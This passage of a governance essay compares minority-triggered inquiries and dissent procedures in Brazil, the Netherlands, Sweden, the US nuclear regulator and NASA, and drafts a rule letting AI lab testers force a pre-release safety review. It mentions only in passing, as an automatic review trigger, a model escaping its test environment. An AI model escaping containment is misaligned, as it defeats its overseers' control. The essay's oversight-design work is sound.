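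Of the people in these countries' cases, Miranda is probably the closest parallel to a worried tester at an AI lab. He knew the details, had already told the person in charge, and had seen no result. The committee gave him a public hearing while the government could still cancel the purchase. In Austria, where an inquiry may examine only completed events, the committee might have had to wait.

On 26 October 2021 the committee approved its final report by seven votes to four. It recommended charges against 78 people and two companies, and accused Bolsonaro of nine offences, including crimes against humanity. But the committee couldn't prosecute anyone. Only the prosecutor-general, Augusto Aras, could charge a sitting president, and Bolsonaro had appointed him. Aras opened preliminary investigations, and in 2022 his office asked the Supreme Court to close most of them.

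In September 2025, almost four years after the report, Justice Flávio Dino ordered the police to open a full investigation of Bolsonaro and others based on the report's findings. By then Bolsonaro had received a long prison sentence in a separate case, for an attempted coup.

The lack of prosecutions doesn't prove that the accusations were sound, because prosecutors may have had good legal reasons to drop some of them. But a decision by someone who owed his post to the accused could not settle whether the accusations were sound. A lab would repeat the mistake if the reviewer's report went only to an executive the chief executive could dismiss.

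### What Brazil adds to Szabó's argument

The pandemic inquiry supports Szabó on the need for a court, but a court doesn't help if the majority ignores it. Pacheco criticised the order against him but obeyed it at once. In Albania, according to a 2014 European Union report that Szabó quotes, the majority had long obstructed opposition inquiries in breach of the constitution and the Constitutional Court's rulings.

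Brazil is a less clear case on evidence rights because the committee's majority decided how to use its strong powers. Bolsonaro's opponents and independent senators happened to hold seven of the eleven seats, so the minority that had demanded the inquiry was part of the majority that ran it. If they had held only four seats, the same committee might still have been set up but obtained very little evidence.

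Those seats had changed hands by 2023, when Bolsonaro's allies, now in opposition, and members close to the farm lobby opened a lower-house inquiry into the Landless Workers' Movement. The movement, an old ally of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, occupies farmland to demand its redistribution. It had occupied several properties that year, so there was something to examine, but party advantage seems to have been the main purpose. Ricardo Salles, the member in charge of the report, had been Bolsonaro's environment minister and hoped to run for mayor of São Paulo, and the hearings often turned into arguments about Lula.

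That August, parties negotiating to join Lula's government replaced their members on the committee, and the opposition lost control of it. The inquiry ended in September without a vote on Salles's report. Replacing the members limited the misuse, but it would have stopped an honest inquiry just as effectively.

In August 2025 the government and the opposition again competed for control of a joint congressional inquiry, this time into unauthorised deductions from the pensions of millions of people. The police had traced the fraud from 2019 to 2024, under both Bolsonaro and Lula, so the inquiry could embarrass either side or give it material to use against the other. Lula's coalition expected to win the chair with Omar Aziz, who had led the pandemic inquiry, but the opposition's candidate, Carlos Viana, beat him by 17 votes to 14. If two votes had switched, the government would have been in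 charge of investigating itself. A lab can avoid that risk by having somebody outside both camps appoint the reviewer before any dispute begins.

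## The Netherlands and Sweden: forced inquiries and work stoppages inside companies

Dutch law lets shareholders, trade unions and companies themselves ask a court in Amsterdam to investigate a company's management, and the court can suspend the chief executive the same day. In Sweden, one safety representative can stop dangerous work on the spot until a government agency decides whether it may continue. Both rights are closer to what a lab would need than a parliamentary inquiry is, because they operate inside companies, where objectors often depend on management for their pay. They can also take effect within a day, while the disputes in Germany and Brazil took months or years.

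### Who can ask for a Dutch company inquiry

The Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, decides these requests. Three judges and two lay experts, such as accountants, hear each case.

Shareholders of a company with issued capital of up to €22.5 million can apply for an inquiry if they hold 10% of that capital or shares with a nominal value of €225,000. In a larger company, they need 1% of the issued capital or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth €20 million. An investor would need thousands of times as much to sue over Anthropic's trust agreement.

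A trade union can apply if it has members at the company and has existed for at least two years, however small its share of the workforce. The company can also apply, through its board or through the supervisory board that many Dutch firms have to oversee their managers. A public prosecutor attached to the court can apply in the public interest.

Individual employees have no such right by default, but a company can grant it to anyone in its articles of association or by contract. A Dutch lab could therefore give its safety staff access to the court by signing an agreement with them. Management could cancel an internal policy on its own, but not that agreement.

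### From the request to the report

Shareholders and unions must first put their objections to management in writing and allow a reasonable time for a response. If that fails, they must convince the court that they have well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy or conduct. They don't have to prove mismanagement, because the investigation is meant to find out whether it occurred. Ekeli's prima facie case works similarly. Five testers with one suspicious result could probably meet such a standard more easily than they could prove that a safeguard fails.

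If the court agrees, it appoints one or more investigators and limits their costs. The investigators may examine the company's records, and directors and employees must answer their questions. These powers go far beyond Delaware's right to inspect books. If the report shows mismanagement, the applicants can ask the court to annul decisions or dismiss directors.

The company pays for the investigation. It can try to recover the money from applicants who had no reasonable grounds for their request, or from directors whom the report shows to be responsible. This discourages frivolous requests without making honest applicants pay, though the risk of having to pay might still deter an engineer more than a pension fund.

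The court can also order immediate measures at any stage, even before it has decided whether to investigate. It can suspend a director, appoint a temporary one, block a decision or put shares under an administrator's control. These measures are supposed to last no longer than the proceedings, which can be long.

### How Nexperia's executives removed their chief executive

Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its owner is the Chinese company Wingtech, whose founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 law to give himself the power to block Nexperia's decisions, because he feared the company would move technology and production out of Europe.

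Members of Nexperia's board petitioned the Enterprise Chamber the next day, according to the law firm CMS. They alleged that Zhang had favoured affiliated Chinese companies at Nexperia's expense, for example by ordering up to $200 million of silicon wafers from a factory he owned when Nexperia needed at most $80 million worth. They also said he had taken away their authority over the company's bank accounts.

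The court suspended Zhang the same day. Its immediate measures also included appointing an independent director and an administrator for Wingtech's shares. About a week later, after hearing both sides, it kept Zhang suspended.

The administrator was probably as important as the suspension, because a sole shareholder can normally dismiss directors who turn against it, and Wingtech could no longer use its votes to do so. OpenAI's directors had no comparable protection in 2023, and three of the four who dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats within days.

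The court did not order an inquiry until 11 February 2026, more than four months after the suspension, when it found well-founded reasons to doubt Nexperia's policy. *Court orders probe into governance at Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the court also refused to lift the earlier measures and said it would appoint two investigators. CMS lists the inquiry's main subjects as conflicts of interest, decision-making within the board, Nexperia's dealings with the Dutch government, and internal disputes.

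The scope was fair to Zhang because it covered both the government's role and his own conduct. The court's October ruling had revealed that American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to be exempt from US export restrictions. The executives may have had good evidence of a conflict of interest, but they acted when two governments also had reasons to want Zhang removed. An investigator should examine both the alleged conflict and the governments' role, and a lab's reviewer should likewise be free to examine the motives of the people who demanded the review.

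### What the dispute cost

On 4 October 2025 the Chinese government stopped exports from Nexperia's operations in China. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (Yicai Global, 2026). Honda had to cut car production in North America, and *Dutch court orders investigation into China-owned Nexperia* (Hamel, 2026) describes a standoff between China and the West that also threatened other carmakers.

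The minister's order and the court's first measures came a day apart, so it is hard to say how much of the conflict each caused. The Chinese government mainly objected to the minister's order, and it began to allow some exports in November. The minister suspended his order later that month, but the court's measures remained and the conflict continued.

By late 2026 Wingtech and Nexperia were also claiming money from each other. In September Wingtech was seeking 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and others (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). A court in Dongguan had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets at Wingtech's request (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026). Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building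 a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim and accuses Nexperia's court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

The court's officials say that Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries have effectively separated from the rest of the company and that Wingtech now controls them. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace the lost supply. As at OpenAI, the people who removed the chief executive had the law on their side but could not make all the employees stay with them.

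They also couldn't make everyone hand over information. Nexperia asked its own Chinese subsidiaries for financial data and received no substantive answer, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). A lab with offices in several countries should make sure its reviewer can read the test logs wherever the lab stores them.

In one of its Chinese lawsuits, Wingtech demanded an end to the Dutch investigation or, failing that, all the shares in Nexperia free of charge. On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered it to withdraw both claims within seven days. According to Wingtech, most of the ruling's obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China.

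In February, Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026) predicted that the investigation would last several months. Nine months later, Wingtech was still trying to stop it, and Zhang had been out of his job for more than a year. The court-appointed officials were asking investors whether they might buy a majority or minority stake, but said they weren't preparing to sell a majority.

These measures go well beyond a minority inquiry right, though the court may have been justified in ordering them because it suspected that the chief executive was harming the company. Five testers who doubt one safeguard need only a short delay and access to the evidence, not anyone's suspension. A lab's owners would resist such a right much less if it could not cause them to lose control of the company.

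### The works council's month

Dutch companies with at least 50 employees must have a works council elected by the staff. The employer must ask for the council's advice before major decisions, such as a takeover, a plant closure or a large investment. It must ask early enough for the advice to make a real difference, and explain the reasons for the decision and the likely effects on staff. The council can hire an expert, normally at the company's expense.

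If the employer decides against the advice, it must give its reasons in writing and wait a month before carrying out the decision. During that month the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber. The court considers only whether a reasonable employer could have made the decision after weighing the interests involved, not whether it was the best one. If it finds that no reasonable employer could have, it can order the company to withdraw the decision and undo its effects.

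An appeal by the council doesn't automatically extend the wait. The month gives the council time to go to court, and after that the employer can go ahead unless the court orders it to hold off. The same arrangement would suit a lab, with a wait of days instead of a month. Management would know the longest delay that staff could cause on their own, and staff would know that someone independent could extend it.

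Two takeover battles show that the effect of a delay depends heavily on what happens during it, although the one-month wait decided neither. In 2003 the British-Dutch steelmaker Corus wanted to sell its aluminium business to the French company Pechiney. The Dutch works council opposed the sale, and the supervisory board of Corus's Dutch subsidiary then refused its consent. Corus asked the Enterprise Chamber to overrule the board, the court declined within days, and the sale collapsed. The objectors won because the supervisory board agreed with them and had a veto. The works council's advice alone would not have permanently stopped the sale.

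In 2007 a Dutch shareholders' association used the inquiry procedure to challenge the bank ABN AMRO, which was selling its American subsidiary LaSalle to Bank of America for $21 billion. On 3 May the Enterprise Chamber blocked the sale until the shareholders had voted on it. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling on 13 July because the law did not require a vote, and the sale went ahead after a ten-week delay. The case shows that a judge who orders a delay can be wrong, so a lab's rule should also let management appeal quickly.

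A works council at a Dutch lab probably could not delay a model's release in this way. The law lists decisions about the business and its organisation, which don't include ordinary product launches. The lab and the council could agree to add releases of the lab's most capable models to that list. But the council represents all the staff, and the 2023 letter from OpenAI's employees suggests that the whole workforce may be more eager to release models than the safety staff are.

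### How one Swedish employee can stop work

Every Swedish workplace with five or more regular employees must have at least one safety representative. The local union normally appoints the representative, or the employees do if there is no local union, so management doesn't make the choice.

Sweden's *Work Environment Act* allows a safety representative to suspend a task that involves "immediate and serious danger to the life or health of an employee". The representative must first ask the employer to remedy the danger. If the employer doesn't do so at once, the work stops until the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket) makes a decision.

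Arbetsmiljöverket's *Suspension of work by safety representatives* describes what happens after a representative stops work. If the employer agrees that the danger exists, the two sides fix it and resume work without having to contact the authority. If they disagree, the employer calls the authority, which normally inspects the workplace the same day or the next and sometimes decides by telephone. The authority either prohibits the work or lets the employer resume it immediately. Either side can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks.

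The employer makes the call because it wants the work to resume. In California, by contrast, a lab can continue with a release while it looks into a complaint, so it has little reason to hurry. If a forced review suspended the release, the lab's management would want to give the reviewer the logs as soon as possible.

Representatives don't have to pay for losses that a stop causes, even if the authority decides that the work was safe. The employer may not obstruct them or give them worse working conditions because of their role, and must pay damages if it does. But Eurofound's *Substantial damages paid dismissed safety steward* points out that their colleagues may lose wages during a stop, so even a representative with full legal protection can face colleagues' anger. At a lab, where many employees own shares in the company, a delayed launch could cost them more than a day's pay.

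The same act contains a less drastic right that comes even closer to a minority inquiry right. A representative may demand safety measures or a particular investigation, and is entitled to the documents needed for the job. The employer must confirm the request in writing immediately and answer without delay. If it doesn't, the representative can ask the authority to consider issuing an order. One representative can make the demand on behalf of colleagues, who don't have to sign anything. A lab could use a similar arrangement to protect testers who are afraid to put their names on a demand.

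### How often representatives use the stop

Arbetsmiljöverket publishes the number of stops that employers contested, along with the requests for measures or investigations that representatives took to the authority.

| Year | Contested stops | Of which about Covid-19 | Inspections after contested stops | Requests for measures or investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 97 | – | 44 | 562 |
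| 2018 | 67 | – | 38 | 464 |
| 2019 | 83 | – | 42 | 640 |
| 2020 | 171 | 103 | 110 | 661 |
| 2021 | 103 | 30 | 62 | 606 |

Employers contested about 104 stops a year on average. Sweden has roughly 96,000 safety representatives, according to union figures in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), so there is about one contested stop a year for every 920 representatives. The total number of stops must be higher, because employers needn't report the ones they accept. Even so, a right that one person can use alone has not paralysed Swedish workplaces. Representatives took more than five times as many disputes to the authority through the milder procedure, which doesn't stop the work.

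These figures show only that the right is rarely used. They don't show how many of the contested stops the authority upheld, which could indicate whether representatives often exaggerate dangers or employers often ignore real ones. A lab that adopted a similar right should publish the outcomes of demands as well as their number.

There is little evidence of misuse. SOU's *De regionala skyddsombudens roll i arbetsmiljöarbetet* (2022), a government inquiry, examined the regional representatives whom unions send to small workplaces. Employers complained that some representatives mixed safety with other union business. The inquiry took the criticism seriously but could not measure how common the problem was. It also found that representatives sometimes did raise other matters, and told employers when they did. These findings cover the representatives' work in general, not work stoppages specifically.

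There is more evidence of pressure on the representatives. In a 2025 survey by the transport workers' union, 18% of its safety representatives said they had been hindered in their work, and another 15% said this happened sometimes (Transport's *Skyddsombudsundersökning 2025*). The union has an interest in such a result, but the focus groups that Arbetsmiljöverket commissioned for its 2024 report also suggested such pressure. Participants from blue-collar unions said that fear of falling out with managers and colleagues deters people from taking the role, especially those without a permanent job. Employers' participants also named potential conflicts as an obstacle.

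Contested stops doubled in 2020, when employers and safety representatives disagreed about how dangerous Covid was. Of the 103 Covid cases, 49 came from health and social care. Contested stops over Covid fell in 2021, which Arbetsmiljöverket attributes partly to employers learning how to protect staff and agreeing more often with representatives about the risk of infection. There were 68 other contested stops in 2020 and 73 in 2021, close to the earlier level. AI safety may resemble the first year of the pandemic for a long time, because each new model can bring dangers that nobody has yet learned to measure.

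### What differs for an AI release

The Swedish right to stop work protects people who work for the employer, including temporary staff. If five testers in Stockholm believed that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, their representative could not use this right to halt the release, because the danger would mainly be to people outside the company. A lab's rule would have to explicitly cover harm to the public.

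Swedish workers who lose a day's wages because of a stoppage may have avoided an injury, so they have more reason than a lab's employees to support the colleague who stopped the work.

The danger may not be immediate either. A worker can fall from an unsafe scaffold at any moment, but months may pass between a model's release and its first serious misuse. Under a strict reading of the Swedish test, the representative would have to wait until it was too late. For a release, a better test is whether the harm would be serious and hard to reverse.

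Disagreement among experts is the hardest difference to deal with. An inspector can often judge a scaffold or an unguarded machine in one visit, but nobody can tell in a day whether a safeguard will withstand thousands of attempts to bypass it, and two competent testers may interpret the same results differently. Almost every release would go ahead if the reviewer had to be certain of a danger before prolonging a delay, and hardly any would if management had to prove that there was no danger.

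The Dutch test is a possible compromise between the two. On the first day, an independent person could decide only whether the testers have well-founded reasons for doubt, such as an unexplained result or a missing test. If they do, the release waits for a review with a fixed deadline, during which somebody repeats the disputed test. Otherwise, the release proceeds at once. The first decision would be about as quick as a Swedish inspection, and nobody would have to resolve a disagreement between experts in an afternoon.

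## The US nuclear regulator and NASA: formal procedures for staff dissent

A single employee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, can make the agency formally review a technical position it has already adopted. NASA gives its engineers a separate chain of command for raising objections. Both agencies deal with the kind of dispute that a lab's testers would have, in which competent experts interpret the same evidence differently. In each agency, its own senior officials make the final decision, whereas an outside inspector settles a Swedish safety stop.

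### How one NRC employee forces a review

The NRC calls this procedure a differing professional opinion. The employee normally has to discuss the disagreement with managers first. If that fails, the employee files a form to identify the disputed position, explain what could happen if the agency keeps it, and propose an alternative. The employee can also name experts they would like on the review panel. An NRC directive (2023) sets out the steps and a time goal for each.

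| Step | Who acts | Goal (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Manager of the dissent programme | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal settlement | Programme manager, employee and deciding official | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | Programme manager and Office of Enforcement, with the deciding official and the employee | 10 |
| Panel's report | Normally three experts | 75 |
| Decision | Head of the office or region concerned, or a deputy | 30 |
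| Appeal, if the employee files one | The agency's top career official or the commissioners | 77 |

The panel normally includes one person from the employee's list. A senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, chairs it. Its members should have no authority over the employee and, as far as possible, should have had no part in forming the disputed position. The panel writes a summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it, which makes it harder for managers to change the question. It can then examine records and interview staff.

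The directive tells the panel to ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives. A lab could copy this rule, because a tester who wants to slow AI development in general may still have found a real flaw in a safeguard.

The panel's report isn't binding. The official who decides usually runs the office or region that issued the disputed document, so they are judging a complaint about their own organisation. They must explain the decision in writing. An employee who loses can appeal. A review panel had recommended this step, according to a presentation by the NRC (2002). The official who hears the appeal doesn't have to appoint a new panel, and nobody inside the agency can overturn their decision.

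Filing a differing professional opinion does not suspend the disputed position, and the employee must still carry out any work that follows from it. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion about the earthquake risk from nearby faults. He argued that the plant should stop operating until its owner had shown that important equipment could withstand the shaking. The panel disagreed with him, and the NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014. The agency let the plant keep running throughout the review, which took more than a year. The panel may well have been right, but if Peck was right, the plant should have been shut down during that time.

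### Objecting before the document is signed

The NRC's other procedure, non-concurrence, applies while a document is still a draft. The document's author, its reviewers and any other staff who contributed to it or must approve it can use the procedure, while other employees need a manager's permission. The employee puts the objection in writing, and a senior manager above the official who will sign the document oversees the response.

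This procedure normally suspends the decision, because under the NRC's rules (2020) the official signs only after the review is complete. In rare cases the official can sign earlier, but must first coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs both dissent procedures. The rules also forbid managers from holding the employee accountable for the delay.

Everyone who has to approve the document receives the objection and the response, and people who have already approved the document can change their minds. At a lab, this would let the fifteen testers who support a release reconsider after reading the objection of the other five, without giving the five any power over the outcome.

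An employee who still disagrees at the end of the process can't stop the document from being signed, but the objection stays on file and goes to the commissioners if the document does. For example, in a paper on changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence on how inspectors should screen their findings.

A lab that copied only the procedure for differing professional opinions would review a model after its release. Non-concurrence comes much closer to what the five testers need, because it starts before the decision is made and normally puts the decision on hold.

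### Few cases, and new deadlines in 2026

NRC staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions annually. Mike King, its executive director for operations, gave this figure in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Any one of the NRC's nearly 3,000 employees can file an opinion, but letting a single person start the process hasn't led to many cases.

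The reviews have been slow. The 2002 panel wanted them to take no more than 120 days. By 2023 the goal for an opinion was 135 business days, or about six months, and the agency didn't always meet it. An appeal could add four months. Non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days.

It is much harder to find out how often employees get their way. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review of both procedures, collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outsiders. Data in the NRC's tracking systems confirmed the complaints about delay, but the systems had no data to confirm the others, such as doubts about reviewers' objectivity. A lab should record from the start whether each review changed the decision, the reasons given for it, or neither.

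Harrison also found that employees and officials wanted different improvements. Employees who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures worked, while the officials who decided the cases mostly complained about the time and staff they required.

The officials' complaint has since gained influence. The ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, directed the NRC to keep any delay caused by a dissent in proportion to the dissent's importance for safety. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a wider reform of the agency. That June the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, brought together former commissioners, managers and staff to discuss the agency's culture, including its dissent procedures.

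In March 2026 the NRC cut its target times to 11 to 15 business days for a non-concurrence and 11 to 21 for a differing professional opinion. It now ranks each case by its importance for safety and checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Reviewers now work on cases full-time instead of fitting them around their normal duties. In two trials, non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days.

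These goals are encouraging because they suggest that a lab could review a difficult technical dispute in two to four weeks. But two trials are very little evidence, and neither tested the procedure for differing professional opinions. The ranking could also prejudge the dispute, because an employee who thinks managers underestimate a danger needs a careful review but may get a brief one if the first screening rates the danger as small. At a lab, somebody outside management should do the ranking, and the people who demanded the review should be able to challenge it.

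### Whether dissent damages a career

Renee Pedersen managed the NRC's dissent procedures for many years. Shortly before she retired, she examined whether employees were afraid to use them (*Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect*, 2018). The agency first withheld the study in full, then released it, with some figures blacked out, in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

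In the study's surveys, the share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, though most of the increase had come by 2009. In the 2015 survey, 20% had heard of someone who got a negative reaction within the past year after raising a differing view. About a third believed that using the formal procedures harmed a person's career, and about half didn't know.

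Roughly 15% of employees said they wouldn't use the procedures, and 82% of those, or about one employee in eight overall, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. At that rate, two or three people in a safety team of twenty might stay silent, which could easily decide whether a demand for a review reaches a threshold of five.

Some of the fear may be justified. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, confirmed several cases in which employees received lower performance ratings immediately after filing a non-concurrence. The inspector general couldn't show that the objections had caused the lower ratings. Pedersen found only about five reports of reprisal over three years, but warned that people who fear retaliation may also be afraid to report it.

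The blacked-out figures came from employees who had filed objections. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) published some of them from a leaked copy. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. Every respondent to the 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions reported negative consequences, but he acknowledges that there may have been only one respondent. About nine people had answered the 2013 survey. These numbers are too small to show how common retaliation is, although even a few reports of it can discourage colleagues.

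NRC employees have civil service job protection, a staff union, an inspector general and written rules against reprisal. Lab employees have much less protection. An NRC employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file an opinion on their behalf, and a lab could offer the same service through somebody outside the company.

### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day and wanted military satellites or telescopes to photograph the wing.

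The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three separate requests for pictures, none of which succeeded. The manager who chaired the team running the mission asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for them. When she found none, she ended the request to the Defense Department. The engineers couldn't show that they needed the pictures without knowing how bad the damage was, and they needed the pictures to find that out. The board concluded that NASA had made the engineers prove the shuttle was unsafe, when its managers should have had to prove it was safe.

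One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He showed it to colleagues but didn't send it to the managers in charge, and later said he hadn't wanted to bypass his superiors. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

The five testers could easily meet the same obstacle. If management required proof that a safeguard fails before giving them access to the model, they could never provide it. The Dutch standard of well-founded doubt would avoid this problem.

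### Engineers with their own boss and budget

The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for a programme's costs or schedule. NASA eventually set up separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health. The engineers in these roles work alongside a programme, but its manager doesn't control their pay or budget. NASA also founded an engineering and safety centre that can run its own tests, so a dissenter doesn't have to rely on the programme's analysis.

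A NASA engineer who disagrees with a decision can now file a formal dissent. Both sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons, then present them to the next level of management and to the technical authority at that level. If they still can't agree, the dispute moves up, if necessary to the administrator, who runs the agency.

A dissent at NASA doesn't stop the work. The programme manager may go ahead while the dispute moves upward, but must tell the next level. NASA has a stronger rule for decisions that put people's lives at risk. The technical authorities must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will bear it, such as the astronauts, must consent. A lab can't copy the consent requirement, because most of the people whom a dangerous model might harm will never hear of the decision. This makes approval by independent technical authorities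 more important.

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposes something similar for labs. He would protect safety teams from dismissal, have the board confirm their members, and pay for them from a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth. His example is OpenAI, where the chief executive appointed the group the board relied on for information. He admits that such teams would slow a company down, and he still wants outside regulation.

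### Starliner: a dissent that changed the decision

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024. Several of its thrusters failed on the approach, and it leaked helium. NASA had planned a stay of about a week but kept the capsule there while engineers tried to explain the failures.

Boeing argued that its tests showed the capsule could bring the crew home safely, but engineers inside NASA weren't convinced. Ground tests suggested that heat had made a seal swell and restrict the flow of propellant, but nobody could reliably predict how the thrusters would behave on the way back. NASA officials publicly acknowledged the disagreement in early August, without naming the dissenters.

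On 24 August, the NASA organisations polled at a formal review supported returning the capsule empty. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, announced the decision and said the agency had lost two shuttles partly because people couldn't get information to the top. Starliner landed safely on 7 September, although another thruster failed during the descent. The astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. The safe landing doesn't prove Boeing right, because even a flight with an unacceptable risk will usually end well.

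The outcome was far better than in 2003. Engineers got the tests they wanted, and the decision-makers heard their doubts. But listening to them was easier because the capsule could stay at the station for months and another company could bring the crew home. A lab may also be able to wait, and it usually has an alternative, since customers can keep using its older models.

NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026, blamed a combination of hardware failures, inadequate testing, mistakes by leaders and a breakdown in culture. Interviewees described shouting in meetings, and some felt that managers dismissed views that didn't fit the outcome they wanted. Jared Isaacman, who had since become NASA's administrator, said that the wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. NASA's managers had a strong reason to want Boeing's capsule to succeed,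 even though the agency doesn't need to make a profit.

The report also covered the years before the launch, when thrusters failed on Starliner's uncrewed flights and NASA accepted the capsule without fully understanding why. The independent technical authorities took part in the reviews that cleared it to carry people. A separate reporting line protects engineers when they object, but it doesn't help when they accept the same incomplete explanation as everyone else.

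NASA also waited until February 2026 to classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its category for the worst accidents. A lab's rule should therefore make some events, such as a model escaping its test environment, trigger a review automatically, so that the review doesn't depend on managers choosing the right label or staff collecting signatures.

### When the same management decides

Managers sometimes hear a dissent fully and overrule it. In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because they thought foam might again break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch, and Discovery returned safely. The two officials had recorded their objections but hadn't appealed, because the astronauts could have sheltered at the space station if the shuttle had been damaged.

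Griffin knew what risk he was accepting, and that would have been on record if the flight had gone wrong. In 2003, managers dismissed the danger without finding out how large it was. A guaranteed review can correct that kind of mistake even if the same people still make the decision. It does much less to stop managers who understand the danger but want to go ahead anyway.

The people Harrison interviewed broadly agreed that the NRC would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That may be enough for a safety agency that answers to Congress. In a lab, the person deciding may gain a great deal from the release, so five testers would have good reason to see such a hearing as a formality.

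Someone who didn't make the original decision should therefore decide on a review. At the NRC, an employee gets a new decision-maker only on appeal, and at NASA a dispute moves up only if the people closest to it can't agree. A lab has fewer levels, so a dispute with the chief executive can go directly to the board. The directors might still approve the release, but they would first have to read the testers' evidence and give their own reasons in writing.

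## A draft rule for an AI lab, worked through with numbers

A rule that lets a minority force a safety review inside an AI lab could fit on one page. The draft below is only an illustration, but most of its clauses address a weakness that has already appeared in a parliament, a company or a safety agency.

1. An enforcement body outside the company keeps a safety roll. The roll lists every employee whose work is to test models for danger, design safeguards or advise on release. It closes on the day management announces a planned release, at least 14 days before the launch.
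2. A quarter of the people on the roll, or any two directors, may demand a review of one named release. They must state one question and give their reasons for doubt.
3. The enforcement body counts the signatures and keeps the names secret. Within two working days, it decides whether the reasons are well founded.
4. If they are, the enforcement body appoints an outside investigator, who gets direct access to the model, the test records and related messages. Employees and executives must answer the investigator's questions.
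5. The investigator reports to all the directors within 21 days of the demand. Management and the people who made the demand may attach comments.
6. The release waits for the report. "Release" includes internal use by anyone outside the team that tests the model.
7. The board may end the wait early, or release the model against the investigator's findings, only by a recorded vote with written reasons.
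8. The same question can delay the same release only once. If management holds up the review, the wait grows by a day for each day lost.
9. The company may not punish anyone for signing a demand or helping the investigator.

### The reason for each clause

The roll lists people by the work they do because a right that belongs to one team can disappear if the lab dissolves that team. OpenAI, for example, reportedly broke up its Preparedness team in August 2026. The roll closes on the day of the announcement so that management can't add ten engineers to it once five testers have started to object.

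The rule also lets two directors trigger a review, because directors seldom depend on the chief executive for their living. On a board of seven, such as Anthropic's, two directors are slightly more than a quarter. The limit of one release and one question comes from Austria, where a court rejected a demand that combined three subjects. The limit also gives the investigator a realistic chance of finishing in three weeks.

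The standard of well-founded reasons comes from Dutch law and requires much less than proof. The names stay secret because many staff won't openly oppose their employer, as the anonymous signatures on the "right to warn" letter showed.

The investigator comes from outside to avoid a problem at the US nuclear regulator, where officials often judge complaints about their own offices. Direct access to files avoids the problem Austria had when a finance minister chose which ones to deliver. The company should pay for the enforcement body several years in advance, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, which rules on disputed content. Otherwise management could threaten the body's budget after an unwelcome decision.

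Twenty-one days is 15 working days, within the nuclear regulator's new target for reviewing a formal dissent. The release has to wait because a report that arrives after launch can't prevent harm the model has already done. The board can override the wait because the right is meant to inform the decision, not to give five people a veto. A director who has to sign written reasons will probably read the report first.

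Allowing only one delay per question keeps a determined group from blocking a release indefinitely. Adding days for obstruction removes management's incentive to stall until time runs out, as majorities in parliaments have often done. The rule bans punishment because secrecy may fail in a small team.

### How many people should have to sign

The best trigger threshold depends on how often staff object to dangerous models and to safe ones. Assume that 20 people are on the roll, that they judge independently, and that five of every 100 planned releases are dangerous. Assume also that each person objects to a dangerous model with a probability of 0.4 and to a safe one with a probability of 0.1.

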